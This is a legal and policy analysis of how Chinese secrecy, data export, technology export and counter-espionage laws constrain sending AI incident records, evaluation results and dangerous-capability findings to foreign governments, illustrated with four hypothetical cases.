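# Chinese secrecy and data export law as a limit on sharing AI risk information abroad

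## Who would share what with whom, and which Chinese laws apply

Chinese laws on state secrets, data exports and technology exports limit the information that people and organisations may send abroad. The authorities can also review activities that may affect national security. None of these laws is about AI safety. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, general statutes on cybersecurity, data and privacy apply to AI systems that handle personal information or important data, and a comprehensive AI law is still under consideration.

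These rules matter to AI safety because companies and laboratories in China build some of the world's most capable AI models. If one of those models causes serious harm, or proves able to, the first people to know will be subject to Chinese law. Foreign governments can learn some things themselves. When a Chinese developer publishes its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), testers abroad can run and examine the model on their own machines. The British government told the UK Parliament that its AI Security Institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". But outsiders cannot reconstruct what happened on a company's servers during an accident, or test a model that its developer has kept in-house. For that information, foreign governments depend on what people in China can lawfully share and are willing to risk sharing.

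### Three sorts of risk information

The term risk information covers incident records, evaluation results and dangerous-capability findings, which differ a good deal in content.

An incident record consists of the logs, reports and analyses of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software on its own, deletes a customer's files, the log will contain a lot of personal data, including the customer's instructions, account names and network addresses. Some of this data may be about people who never used the agent.

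An evaluation result is the outcome of a planned test, such as the share of two hundred programming tasks that a model solved. Another tester cannot check that score without the tasks, the prompts, the settings and the software around the model. These technical details are the sensitive part, and the shared material may contain no personal data.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model can materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The finding can be stated in one sentence, such as "the model gives a beginner useful help in growing a dangerous virus." That sentence contains no personal data and almost no technology. But the full report would probably reproduce the model's answers, which contain the technical help itself.

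How much of the file is sent abroad therefore matters as much as what kind of file it is. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines "data" as any record of information in electronic or any other form, so even a one-line email counts. But Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported the regulator's position that the export controls mainly cover personal information and important data, and that other data may leave freely. Important data is data whose leak, alteration or destruction may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A company that strips the names from a log, or cuts a report down to its conclusion, might move it out of a controlled class. This does not work with a state secret, because the law may protect the bare fact itself.

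### Senders and recipients

Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires every organisation and citizen in China to guard state secrets. The heavier duties, such as keeping secrecy staff and reviewing information before publication, fall on state organs and on institutions that handle secrets. The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise wrote, in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, that the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. The same parties must also protect work secrets, which are information that an agency produces or obtains in its work and that is not a state secret but would have adverse effects if it leaked.

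A private developer with no government contracts is therefore the least restricted sender. It has to be careful with any secrets it comes across and follow the rules on data and technology, but it does not ordinarily classify anything. A ministry, by contrast, routinely holds state secrets and work secrets, and has its own powers over what becomes secret. A state-backed laboratory may resemble either, depending on who pays for a project and whether it involves classified work, so two teams in the same building could have different duties.

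China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also hard to classify. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. People with such connections could pass a message abroad, but their connections don't give them legal authority to do so.

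Which laws apply also depends on who receives the information. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars everyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. This is known as a blocking rule. It plainly covers foreign courts and police forces. Whether it covers regulators is less clear, because many do other work besides investigating and fining companies.

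An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, seems even less like a law enforcement body. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, stressed that it "is not a regulator". A cautious Chinese lawyer might still hesitate, because the British government has also announced a criminal misuse team at the institute that works jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. A report sent to another team at the institute may well reach that one.

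Publishing a finding avoids the need to choose a recipient, because every foreign government can read it. But anyone else can read it too, which for a finding about pathogens or software flaws is a serious drawback regardless of the law.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese rules are ranked, and a rule's rank affects how firmly it binds and how quickly officials can change it. The Legislation Law sets out the ranks, and China Daily provides an English text, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Statutes rank below the constitution and are adopted by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee. Administrative regulations rank next, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues them to carry out statutes. One example is the 74-article regulation implementing the state secrets law, in force since September 2024 and reported in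 state news agency Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

Ministries and similar bodies may write rules within their own fields. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies unless a statute or a State Council measure gives it grounds to do so. Rules from different ministries have equal authority, and when two conflict, the State Council decides which applies. A developer's report could fall under the cyberspace regulator as data and under the commerce ministry as technology, and permission from one would not bind the other.

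Recommended national standards, which carry the prefix GB/T, are outside this hierarchy and formally voluntary. But some of them largely determine what a law covers in practice, because a statute may use a term such as "important data" and leave it to be defined elsewhere. Cory called one such standard, GB/T 43697-2024 on classifying and grading data, the technical backbone of the important data system, because regulators in each industry must follow it when they draw up their own catalogues.

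In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export catalogue, which lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), is based on higher-ranking law, namely the Foreign Trade Law, which is a statute, and a State Council regulation on technology trade. The ministries invited comments until 15 November but required exporters to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, a duty that a company would have missed if it tracked only new statutes.

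### The agencies and their powers

The secrecy administration, called the National Administration of State Secrets Protection in Shine's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), is the specialist body for state secrets. Alone or with other central bodies, it sets the scope of what counts as secret. When an organ or institution is unsure whether a matter is secret, or there is a dispute over whether it is, the national office or a provincial one decides under Article 25 of the text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024).

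The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates data security and runs the security assessment, the review that important data must pass before it leaves the country. Cory, drawing on the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, pointed out that the regulator formally belongs to the Communist Party's Central Committee, not the State Council, and that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a given decision reflects regulation or party direction. He also found no public record of direct dealings between the regulator and any US government agency. Cory was arguing before a US congressional commission for a tougher American policy, and his tone reflects that, but these facts about the regulator affect any plan to send AI risk information to Washington with its approval.

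The commerce and science ministries keep the export catalogue. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, plays a less visible role. State security organs can classify matters within their own work, investigate suspected leaks and, with approval, obtain data from companies. The police have similar powers. Industry regulators, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, supervise data in their own sectors.

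These agencies apply six regimes. The state secrets law forbids disclosing matters that authorised bodies have classified because a leak could harm national security or interests. Secrecy rules for science and technology extend that protection to research. Data export law requires official procedures before personal information and important data go abroad, and it controls core data, the most sensitive class, more strictly. The blocking rule requires Chinese approval before anyone hands data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement. Technology export controls ban the transfer of listed know-how or require a licence for it. National security review lets the authorities examine data handling that may affect national security, and their decision is final under Article 24 of the Data Security Law.

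### Four test cases

Whether all this would stop a warning depends on the combination of sender, content and recipient. Four invented cases cover the main combinations.

1. A private developer finds that its model gives real help with a pathogen, and wants to send the full report to the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody has asked for the report, and the recipient is a government body without regulatory powers. The difficulty is the technical content. In the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters about the October proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said that certain technology concerning pathogenic microorganisms would go on the prohibited list. A short warning without the laboratory detail would be easier to send, and less useful to the institute.

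2. A Chinese company's AI agent damages servers in another country, and a regulator there asks for logs that the company stores in China. This time the request comes from a foreign authority with power over the company. Refusal may bring a penalty abroad and compliance a penalty at home. The logs also contain personal data, and a summary is unlikely to satisfy an investigator who wants to establish what the agent did and when.

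3. A state-backed laboratory finds that an unreleased model discovers software flaws unaided, and wants to publish. It has no particular foreign recipient in mind. Its ties to the state make the secrecy rules more pressing than they would be for a private firm, and the subject is one that MOFCOM proposes to control: AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would become a restricted technology. A paper stating that the model has the ability, however, transfers far less than a paper explaining how to build one.

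4. A ministry learns of a grave incident at a Chinese laboratory and considers warning Washington. It might learn quickly, since China tightened its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents to regulators in November 2025. The warning itself could be a few sentences long, and there may soon be a route for it: China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press. The ministry is bound by secrecy law like everyone else, but the state it belongs to also decides what is secret, so the obstacle here is at least as much political as legal.

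The statutes settle only part of any of these cases. They show what officials may punish, which is a great deal in this field. The lawyer Ross (2024) noted in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets, which covers a broad range of topics. Only the enforcement record shows what officials do punish, and that record is patchy. When China's cybersecurity reviewers investigated the American chipmaker Micron in 2023, they never disclosed the specific factual basis for their security concerns, according to Cory. A lack of reported punishments is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the authorities were lenient or that everyone had kept quiet.

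Precedent is the best evidence of how Chinese officials act under pressure. In the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 and the first weeks of COVID-19, they had information about a spreading danger that other governments urgently wanted, much like the ministry in case 4. The comparison is imperfect because an epidemic soon becomes visible abroad, while an accident inside an AI laboratory may not. Publications by Chinese developers show what the authorities tolerate, but not what a company's lawyers removed from the draft.

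## The state secrets law and its 2024 revision

China's legislature passed the Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. The current version took effect on 1 May 2024. Under Article 2, a matter is a state secret if it bears on national security and interests, if an authorised body has classified it by the legal procedure, and if only a limited group may know it for a limited time. A private AI developer would rely on the second condition. Read literally, the article does not make a test result a state secret unless an authorised body has classified it, however alarming the result is.

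The law's list of subjects offers a developer much less protection. In the National People's Congress's English text, Article 13 covers secrets about major policy decisions, national defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, state security work and criminal investigations. The secrecy administration may add other matters. If a leak in one of these fields may harm national security or interests, the responsible body should classify the matter. The article does not mention AI, but a serious AI incident could come under several headings, including diplomacy if it involved another country.

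Officials classify information using detailed lists called secrecy scopes. Under Article 12 of the State Council's implementing regulation, each list names specific items and gives their classification level, their secrecy period, the people who may know them and the rank of the body that produces them. The law requires officials to publish these lists only within the relevant circles. Some lists are themselves secret, which Article 8 of the secrecy administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025, expressly allows for. A developer may therefore be unable to check whether a list includes, for example, a model's ability to find software flaws.

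### Levels, periods and the power to classify

Articles 14, 17 and 20 set out three levels, whose English names vary between translations.

| Level | Harm to national security and interests from a leak | Longest ordinary period | Who may classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial organs, and bodies they authorise |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus organs of larger cities and bodies they authorise |
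| Confidential | Some harm | 10 years | As for secret |

Secrecy lapses at the end of the period unless the classifying body or its superior extends it. It can also end sooner if an agency officially announces a matter it kept secret while working on it, because Article 20 treats the announcement as declassification.

The power to classify belongs to "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state organs and institutions involved with state secrets, so an ordinary private company does not have it. Within an organ or unit, the employee handling a matter proposes its classification level, and the head or a designated officer approves it.

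An agency could delegate the power to classify information to a state-backed laboratory. The 2025 rules let an agency authorise a body that produces an average of at least six new secrets a year over three years, or one that does classified work on the agency's behalf. The authorisation must be in writing, normally lasts no more than five years, and does not allow the recipient to delegate further. A laboratory with a classified contract could thus be authorised to classify its own findings under that contract.

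When it is unclear whether a matter is secret, officials must treat it as secret until someone decides. If a ministry receives an incident record that seems to meet the legal test but appears on no list, Article 25 of the implementing regulation requires it to assign a provisional level, protect the record accordingly and refer the question within ten working days. The national secrecy administration decides on proposals from central organs and on anything proposed as top secret, and provincial offices decide on the rest. They have another ten working days, so the record can stay restricted for about four weeks. If agencies disagree about an existing classification, Article 26 requires them to apply the highest level proposed until the dispute is resolved.

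An official also cannot avoid a classification by shortening the document. Under Article 18 of the regulation, a text that summarises, rearranges or elaborates an existing secret takes the same classification level. The 2024 law offers some relief, because Article 19 now lets classifiers mark the exact passages that are secret. If a ministry marked only the technical passages of an accident report, it would be easier to argue that a warning that omits them contains no secret.

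### How an agency may give a secret to a foreign party

Chinese agencies can lawfully share state secrets with foreigners. Article 30 of the 2010 law required the agency to get approval from the competent department of the State Council or of a provincial government, and to sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the 2024 revision omits both details and requires only that agencies follow the relevant state provisions, as NPC Observer's side-by-side comparison shows.

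Article 44 of the implementing regulation restores part of what the legislature removed. The agency must review and assess the proposed disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and ensure that secrecy requirements are met. But the regulation does not name an approving authority or set a deadline. Article 28 of the law still requires approval from the "competent departments" before anyone carries or transmits secret material out of the country, but the law no longer specifies which departments these are or their level of government.

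Morrison Foerster described Article 37 as a new mechanism for exporting state secrets and thought the implementing rules might borrow the framework for data exports. The regulation that followed in July 2024 does not include such a framework. An official who wants to send a warning abroad therefore has a short list of steps to follow, but no public timetable for them.

The law is stricter about how secrets are handled than about whether they may be shared. Article 28 forbids anyone to mail or ship secret material abroad, and Article 29 forbids sending secrets over the internet without protection that meets national standards. Top secret material may not leave the country unless the state provides otherwise. So even a ministry with permission to share a classified incident record could not send it by ordinary email.

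The confidentiality agreement may be harder to arrange than the transport, because before disclosing a dangerous AI incident, the Chinese agency would have to get a promise of secrecy from a government that would want to alert its own companies and allies. This route is also open only to organs and units. Neither the law nor the regulation provides one for a private company or citizen that learns a secret.

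### What the 2024 revision changed

The revision left the definition, fields and levels of state secrets largely unchanged. A prominent addition, Article 3, writes the Communist Party's leadership into the law and makes a central secrecy body responsible for strategy and for coordinating major matters. Article 3 doesn't support Ross's reading that this Party body decides what is secret and when someone may disclose it, and Article 15 leaves the lists to the secrecy administration. But telling Washington about a grave AI accident would surely be a "major matter", and few ministries would do it without asking the body first.

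Article 64 adds work secrets to the law. The October 2023 draft covered information whose leak would hinder an agency's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final text requires only that a leak would cause "certain adverse effects", which is vaguer and probably wider, and leaves the details to separate rules. Under Article 73 of the implementing regulation, central organs draw up lists of work secrets for their own fields, and officials responsible for a serious leak face disciplinary action. An unclassified ministry memo about an AI incident could easily qualify as a work secret, since embarrassment to the ministry is arguably an adverse effect.

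Article 36 of the revision also requires agencies to protect data that become secret when combined. Under the 2025 rules, if no list covers the combination but the combined data are precise or extensive enough to meet the general test for a state secret, the agency must protect them first and then ask the central body in charge of that field. This could affect a national database of AI incidents. Several hundred records of failed agents could show which Chinese systems have the same weakness, even though one company's record may reveal little. A regulator could then be free to share any single record but not the collection, which would be more useful to a foreign government studying accidents.

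Companies also have duties, which depend on what they do. Under Article 34, network operators must stop transmitting suspected secrets that users post, keep the records, report the matter and delete the information when the authorities require it. Under the implementing regulation, an operator that fails to deal with a leak or to cooperate with investigators can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Firms that do certain kinds of classified work, including weapons research and building classified information systems, need a secrecy licence. To qualify for classified work, a firm must normally have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and use only Chinese nationals on the work. An AI developer that takes on classified work therefore has secrecy duties much closer to those of a state body.

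Staff with access to secrets face tighter limits when they leave. The 2010 law imposed a cooling-off period during which they could not take jobs in breach of the rules. Article 46 now also restricts foreign travel during that period, and the duty of secrecy continues after it ends. Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that the draft's travel limits would extend to retirees. Article 53 of the implementing regulation adds an exit interview and a signed pledge, and forbids former staff to use secrets for anyone else. A researcher who left a classified project could not lawfully share its dangerous-capability findings with a foreign AI safety institute, even years later.

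The justice ministry and the secrecy administration explained the new rules mainly by saying that digitisation had made leaks and thefts more varied and harder to detect, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024). Some of the changes, however, limit classification. Article 15 now requires the lists of secrets to be necessary and reasonable, and Article 24 replaces periodic reviews of existing secrets with annual ones.

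### Penalties and neighbouring offences

The secrecy law's own penalties are fairly mild. Article 57 provides for disciplinary action and confiscation of illegal gains for twelve kinds of misconduct, such as taking secret material abroad without approval, and has a general clause for other breaches. Officials can also be disciplined under Article 58 for classifying too little or too much, if the consequences are serious. Article 62 refers crimes to the criminal law, which carries far heavier sentences.

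The main offence, under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, is unlawfully supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation or person outside China. The ordinary sentence is five to ten years in prison, according to China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, and minor ones carry up to five years or a lighter penalty. Espionage, under Article 110, carries at least ten years in ordinary cases, according to China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Article 110 applies to people who join a spy organisation or accept a mission from one, so it would matter here only if the authorities regarded the foreign recipient as a spy organisation.

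Article 111 reaches well beyond classified material because it also covers "intelligence." The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000) defined intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are not yet public or, under the relevant rules, should not be made public. Unlawfully supplying intelligence is normally treated as a minor case, like supplying a state secret at the "confidential" level, but the sentence rises with the harm done. Supplying one item at the "secret" level brings five to ten years in prison, and one "top secret" item brings at least ten. The court allowed the death penalty for the most serious cases.

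A missing secrecy label is not a sure defence either. Under Article 5 of the same interpretation, a person who supplies an unmarked item to a foreigner is guilty of supplying state secrets if they knew or should have known that it related to national security. Lawyers can read "unmarked" as covering only secrets that someone forgot to label, or as also covering material that no one ever classified. For a developer, the choice of reading mostly affects the name of the offence and the length of the sentence, because unclassified material may count as intelligence anyway.

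Under the interpretation, sending state secrets or intelligence to a foreign recipient over the internet falls under Article 111. For posting material online, the court mentioned only state secrets, and serious cases fall under Article 398, a separate offence. A laboratory that publishes an unclassified finding therefore has a somewhat better legal argument than one that emails it privately to a foreign government. That argument could still fail, because foreigners can read what is posted online.

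The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law is worded even more broadly. Its definition of espionage, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), includes illegally providing state secrets, intelligence or any other document, data, material or article related to national security. Under the Chinese text of Article 4, the foreign party need not be a spy organisation or its agent, so a foreign AI safety institute could be the recipient in such a case.

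Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law, Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China* pointed out that the legislature did not define the added category. NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre, warned that the authorities could consider any document or data relevant to national security. The warning fairly describes the vagueness but leaves out the word "illegally", which means that someone who hands over a document must still break some rule in doing so. For unclassified AI data, the most likely rules are the controls on data and technology exports. The change is also smaller than it looks, because the court's definition of intelligence had already covered unclassified, non-public matters for more than twenty years.

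### The dispute over the revision

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the 2024 revision changed for companies. Ross saw a wide new risk. He read Article 8 as obliging every organisation, including private and foreign firms, to appoint someone responsible for secrecy. He thought that work secrets might include information gathered through ordinary research and due diligence, and linked this worry to the previous year's raids on consultancies. He also expected Article 17, which delegates the power to classify, to make firms censor themselves because they would no longer know who might declare something secret.

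Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* defended the revision as mostly codifying existing practice. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required civil servants to keep work secrets, and the United States has a comparable category, "controlled unclassified information". Secrecy inspectors' powers to read files and question people, which alarmed some foreign companies, had been in the implementing regulation since 2014.

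The law's text mostly supports Geotechnopolit on whom the law binds. Article 8 applies only to organs and units, so a private developer that handles no secrets doesn't have to appoint a secrecy officer. Article 64 likewise covers what organs and units produce or obtain in their work, so a company's own test results do not become work secrets merely because a ministry would find them awkward. The position is different for information the company gets from a ministry, for example in a briefing on another developer's accident.

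Ross's reading of Article 17 is partly right. The 2010 law already allowed delegation, but the revision lets the secrecy administration and its provincial offices authorise bodies that cannot get authority in the ordinary way. Ross and Morrison Foerster both gave urgency as an example, but the article doesn't mention it. The 2025 rules instead list a body with no clear superior and a request that spans several fields. They also cover any other case where the secrecy office sees a need, which leaves about as much discretion as Ross feared.

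Geotechnopolit's account also has a gap, because at least one kind of work secret does bind private firms directly. As Geotechnopolit acknowledged, the Counter-Espionage Law requires every citizen and organisation to keep the work secrets of counter-espionage agencies. The vagueness that worries Ross is also real, though most of it predates 2024. A private developer considering whether to warn a foreign government has more to fear from the Criminal Law's old offence of supplying intelligence than from the new articles on work secrets.

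### Case 1: a private firm's own finding

The private developer in case 1 wants to send its full pathogen report to the UK AI Security Institute. If the firm does no classified work, neither the law nor the regulation requires it to submit the report for classification. Article 29 of the 2025 rules forbids agencies to classify trade secrets, and an unpublished test of a company's own product will often be a trade secret. The finding is therefore almost certainly not a state secret when the firm discovers it.

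That protection is limited because the 2025 rules rank below the statute, under which matters of science and technology should be secret if a leak may harm national security. An official could argue that a finding about biological weapons is more than a trade secret. The separate rules on technical secrets might strengthen that argument.

An agency could also classify the matter later. This would most likely happen after the firm reports its finding to a ministry, which then writes and classifies its own assessment. Since the law protects "matters" rather than particular documents, officials could then tell the firm that the content of its original report is secret too. However, Article 29 also forbids classifying anything that is already lawfully public or whose spread the authorities can no longer control. If the British institute already had the report, classification would come too late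 on a natural reading of the rule.

Besides risking later classification, the firm might learn the legal status of its report only after somebody has come under investigation for sending it. When investigators suspect a leak, Article 53 of the law lets them ask the secrecy administration or a provincial office whether the material was a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulation extends this to intelligence. The office has 30 days to answer and can extend that by another 30. It must apply secrecy law and the official lists, but the regulation does not specify whether it must use the lists as they stood on the day the firm sent its report.

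The firm can't easily settle the question beforehand. The procedure for unclear matters is for organs and units, so it gives a private company no right to a ruling. The firm could ask a ministry informally, but that would disclose the finding to officials, who might then classify it. Sending only the conclusion would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even a conclusion can be intelligence if it is not public and bears on national security. "Our model helps people to grow dangerous viruses" could well meet that test.

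### Case 4: a ministry that wants to warn Washington

The ministry in case 4 has learned of a grave incident at a Chinese laboratory. As a central organ, it can classify information at every level, so it has far more control over the legal status of its information than a company has. If the incident is not on any list and does not seem to meet the general test, the ministry can leave the information unclassified. The information might still be a work secret, but the published rules on work secrets set out no procedure for disclosing them abroad, and a decision by the ministry's own leadership would probably be enough to allow it.

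Officials lose most of this freedom once the incident matches an item on a list, because the 2025 rules require them to use exactly the level given there. The ministry would have to complete the review and the confidentiality agreement before telling Washington anything that contained the secret. If another body had classified the matter first, such as a defence agency that funded the laboratory, the ministry might also need that body's consent, which the rules require before anyone outside the original circle may learn a secret.

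Officials who wanted to warn foreign governments quickly would have some legal arguments. Article 29 forbids classifying matters that the public needs to know widely, and the spread of an AI system through public networks might well qualify. The ministry could also make an official announcement, which would declassify its own secret and inform every foreign government at once. China has faced the same choice with epidemics, some details of which were once secret. But a public announcement would expose the ministry to domestic criticism that a private message might avoid.

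Neither the law nor the regulation contains an exception for urgent warnings. The emergencies they cover are mostly leaks, which an agency must report within 24 hours of discovery. The state also offers commendations to people who protect secrets in a crisis, as Xinhua reported. No clause lets an official warn a foreign government first and seek approval afterwards. Sending a warning also carries more career risk than withholding one. Officials can in principle be disciplined for excessive secrecy as well as for leaks, but a leak to Washington would be easy to trace to the sender, while the harm from an unsent warning might be hard to blame on anyone.

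## Secrecy rules for science and technology

The state secrets law lists science and technology among its fields but does not specify which research results it covers. The science ministry and the secrecy administration did so in the Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy, which took effect on 16 November 2015 and replaced a version from 1995. The two bodies appear not to have revised the Provisions since, so they are still based on the law as it stood before 2024. Defence research follows separate rules.

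### Which results officials may classify

Under Article 9, a scientific or technical matter should become a state secret if leaking it could weaken China's capacity for defence or public security, reduce its international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back its long-term economic and social development, or damage its reputation, interests and foreign relations. The competitiveness test extends well beyond weapons research and, read literally, could cover a better way of training a chatbot.

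Article 11 bars officials from classifying a matter that is already public in China or abroad, or one whose circulation they could hardly control. They also may not classify a matter that has no international competitive value and no bearing on defence or public security. Article 10 reserves the "top secret" level for technology whose leak would do especially serious harm. The 2025 classification rules also call for agencies to keep classification minimal and precise.

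### Who decides, and whether private companies must ask

In a research institute that has the power to classify, as in any other agency, staff propose a classification and the head or a designated officer approves it. Yangtze University's 2016 secrecy rules also require departments to send anything at the "secret" or "top secret" level to the university's leadership. Each research group with a classified project also appoints its own secrecy officer.

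For state-funded research, Article 17 of the Provisions calls for classification at fixed stages, such as project approval, evaluation of results and final acceptance. This works well when the sponsor can foresee what will be sensitive, but dangerous capabilities in AI models often surprise the people who train them, so an unclassified project may produce one halfway through. Article 15 covers this situation by requiring whoever produces a matter that needs classification to protect it first and then get a decision. An institute without the power to classify asks its superior body or, if it has none, the ministry in charge of its field. If there is no such ministry, it asks the provincial science department.

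It is uncertain how far this applies to private companies without state funding. Article 3 applies the Provisions to organs and units involved with technical secrets and to individuals who do secrecy work, which seems to leave out a firm that has never handled a secret. But the last step of Article 15 is for bodies with neither a superior nor a ministry, which describes an independent company better than it describes most state institutes. Article 15 also requires individuals who produce a result that meets the Article 9 test to apply to the provincial science department, but only after an evaluation has confirmed that the result is mature and reliable, so an alarming first test score would be unlikely to qualify.

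A company's lawyer could answer that ministry rules alone cannot create such a duty, and could also invoke trade secret protection. This is a reasonable argument, but the company might have to make it to the officials investigating it. Article 15 therefore gives the private developer in case 1 another reason for caution, even if it probably doesn't require the firm to submit its pathogen report.

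### Review before papers, talks and foreign collaboration

The strictest review applies to classified projects. Under Article 34, the institution must itself complete a secrecy review before anyone on the project publishes a paper, applies for a patent, exhibits the work or takes part in foreign exchanges. The Provisions set no deadline for the review and give the researcher no appeal. Article 34 also generally bars the institution from hiring foreigners for the project. Article 29 requires staff with access to secrets to notify the institution's secrecy office before any foreign scientific or business activity.

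The Provisions have no equivalent step-by-step procedure for unclassified work, but Article 30 forbids institutions and individuals from including technical secrets in public lectures, open joint research, exhibitions, online material or papers. Organs and units must also review information before they release it, so a cautious institute has good reason to check every AI paper. Its managers may be able to hold back a paper that contains no secret. At Yangtze University, for example, staff and students need approval to spread "internal matters", which the university's rules define as information that is not a state secret but is unsuitable for release for now.

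The Provisions also try to protect researchers who cannot publish. Under Article 38, institutions awarding prizes or assessing professional titles may not hold secrecy against people who develop technical secrets, and must judge their unpublished papers fairly. This is reasonable, but it also removes one incentive for researchers to press for publication.

For foreign collaboration that involves a secret, the Provisions still name the approving authorities, which the 2024 law no longer does.

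| Level of the technical secret | Who may approve giving it to a foreign party |
|---|---|
| Confidential | The responsible central department, or the responsible department of a provincial government |
| Secret | The responsible central department |
| Top secret | In principle nobody; if it is truly necessary, the science ministry, after the responsible central department agrees |

After approval, the approving department has ten working days to register its decision with the science authorities, so registration need not delay a warning. If Article 32 of the Provisions still applies under the revised law, an official who wanted to share a classified AI finding would at least know whom to ask.

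### Does a dangerous-capability finding meet the test?

Some findings plainly describe a weakness in China's defences. If testers discover that a model can break into the control software of Chinese power stations, a leak would show attackers which systems are vulnerable. A finding that a model helps people grow viruses is harder to classify because it describes a danger to every country. Telling a foreign health ministry about it would not obviously weaken China, although the laboratory detail could help an attacker anywhere.

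A capability can also be a national advantage. Chinese agencies might want to use a model that finds flaws in foreign software before foreign companies repair them, and disclosure could prevent that. Officials could then cite defence, competitiveness or both as grounds for secrecy. The competitiveness argument is stronger for the training method than for the test result, though rivals would learn from the result that the capability is achievable.

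The exclusion for matters already public abroad should help here, because American companies have openly described models with similar abilities. Chinese authorities are deeply worried that Mythos, a cybersecurity model from the American company Anthropic, could exploit software flaws, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But how much the exclusion helps depends on how broadly officials define the "matter". People abroad know that AI models can find software flaws, but they may not know that a particular unreleased Chinese model can do so, how well, or at what cost. The Provisions do not specify which description counts, and an official who wants to classify the finding will choose the narrower one.

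Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can hardly control who knows the model's test results. Findings about such models should therefore be much harder to classify as secret than findings about models still inside the laboratory.

Reputation is the most worrying of the four grounds, because almost any safety failure could embarrass China. But under Article 11, a finding cannot be a technical secret, however embarrassing, if it has no competitive value and no bearing on defence or public security. A chatbot's poor score on a test of medical advice should therefore be excluded, but a finding that it helps with biological weapons probably would not be, since that bears on public security.

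### The summary and the full protocol

When officials classify a technical matter, Article 18 requires them to identify its "key points", the core information that must stay protected. Article 19 lists the main kinds, including critical know-how, parameters and processes, data from sensitive fields, and the aims and methods of classified projects. Stating that an AI model passed the threshold reveals none of this information, although the full test protocol contains a good deal of it.

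A developer or institute whose finding has not yet been classified can make a good case for releasing a one-sentence statement of the finding while withholding the test protocol. The case is weaker once the project is classified, because the project's aims may also be secret, and the sentence reveals what the testers were looking for. A summary of an existing secret is also classified at the same level as the secret. Even if the sentence is released, it may be of limited use, because foreign officials can interpret it only if they know the threshold.

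A separate rule covers findings that are themselves software flaws, whether or not they are secret. In July 2021 the industry ministry, the cyberspace regulator and the police ministry issued provisions on security flaws in network products (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). The provisions apply to hardware and software, and to any person or organisation that looks for flaws, including private firms. Article 9 forbids giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021). It also forbids publishing tools for exploiting flaws. A Chinese laboratory may thus report a flaw in an American product to the company that makes it, but not to the American government or the UK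 AI Security Institute. Product providers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, which gives parts of the Chinese state early access to unrepaired ones. The ministry shares reported flaws through its database with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team, through which, the Atlantic Council found, they can reach organisations with offensive missions.

### Frontier models as national security assets

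Officials have discussed going further. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The state planning agency also attended. Two of Reuters' anonymous sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones, and one said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The scope was still undecided, and the sources did not know whether the measures would take effect.

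The proposed offence could affect private developers more than anything in the 2015 Provisions, because proprietary technology is not necessarily a state secret. Much would depend on whether "technology" included test results. A finding alone is not clearly technology, but a test protocol that reveals how a model works might be.

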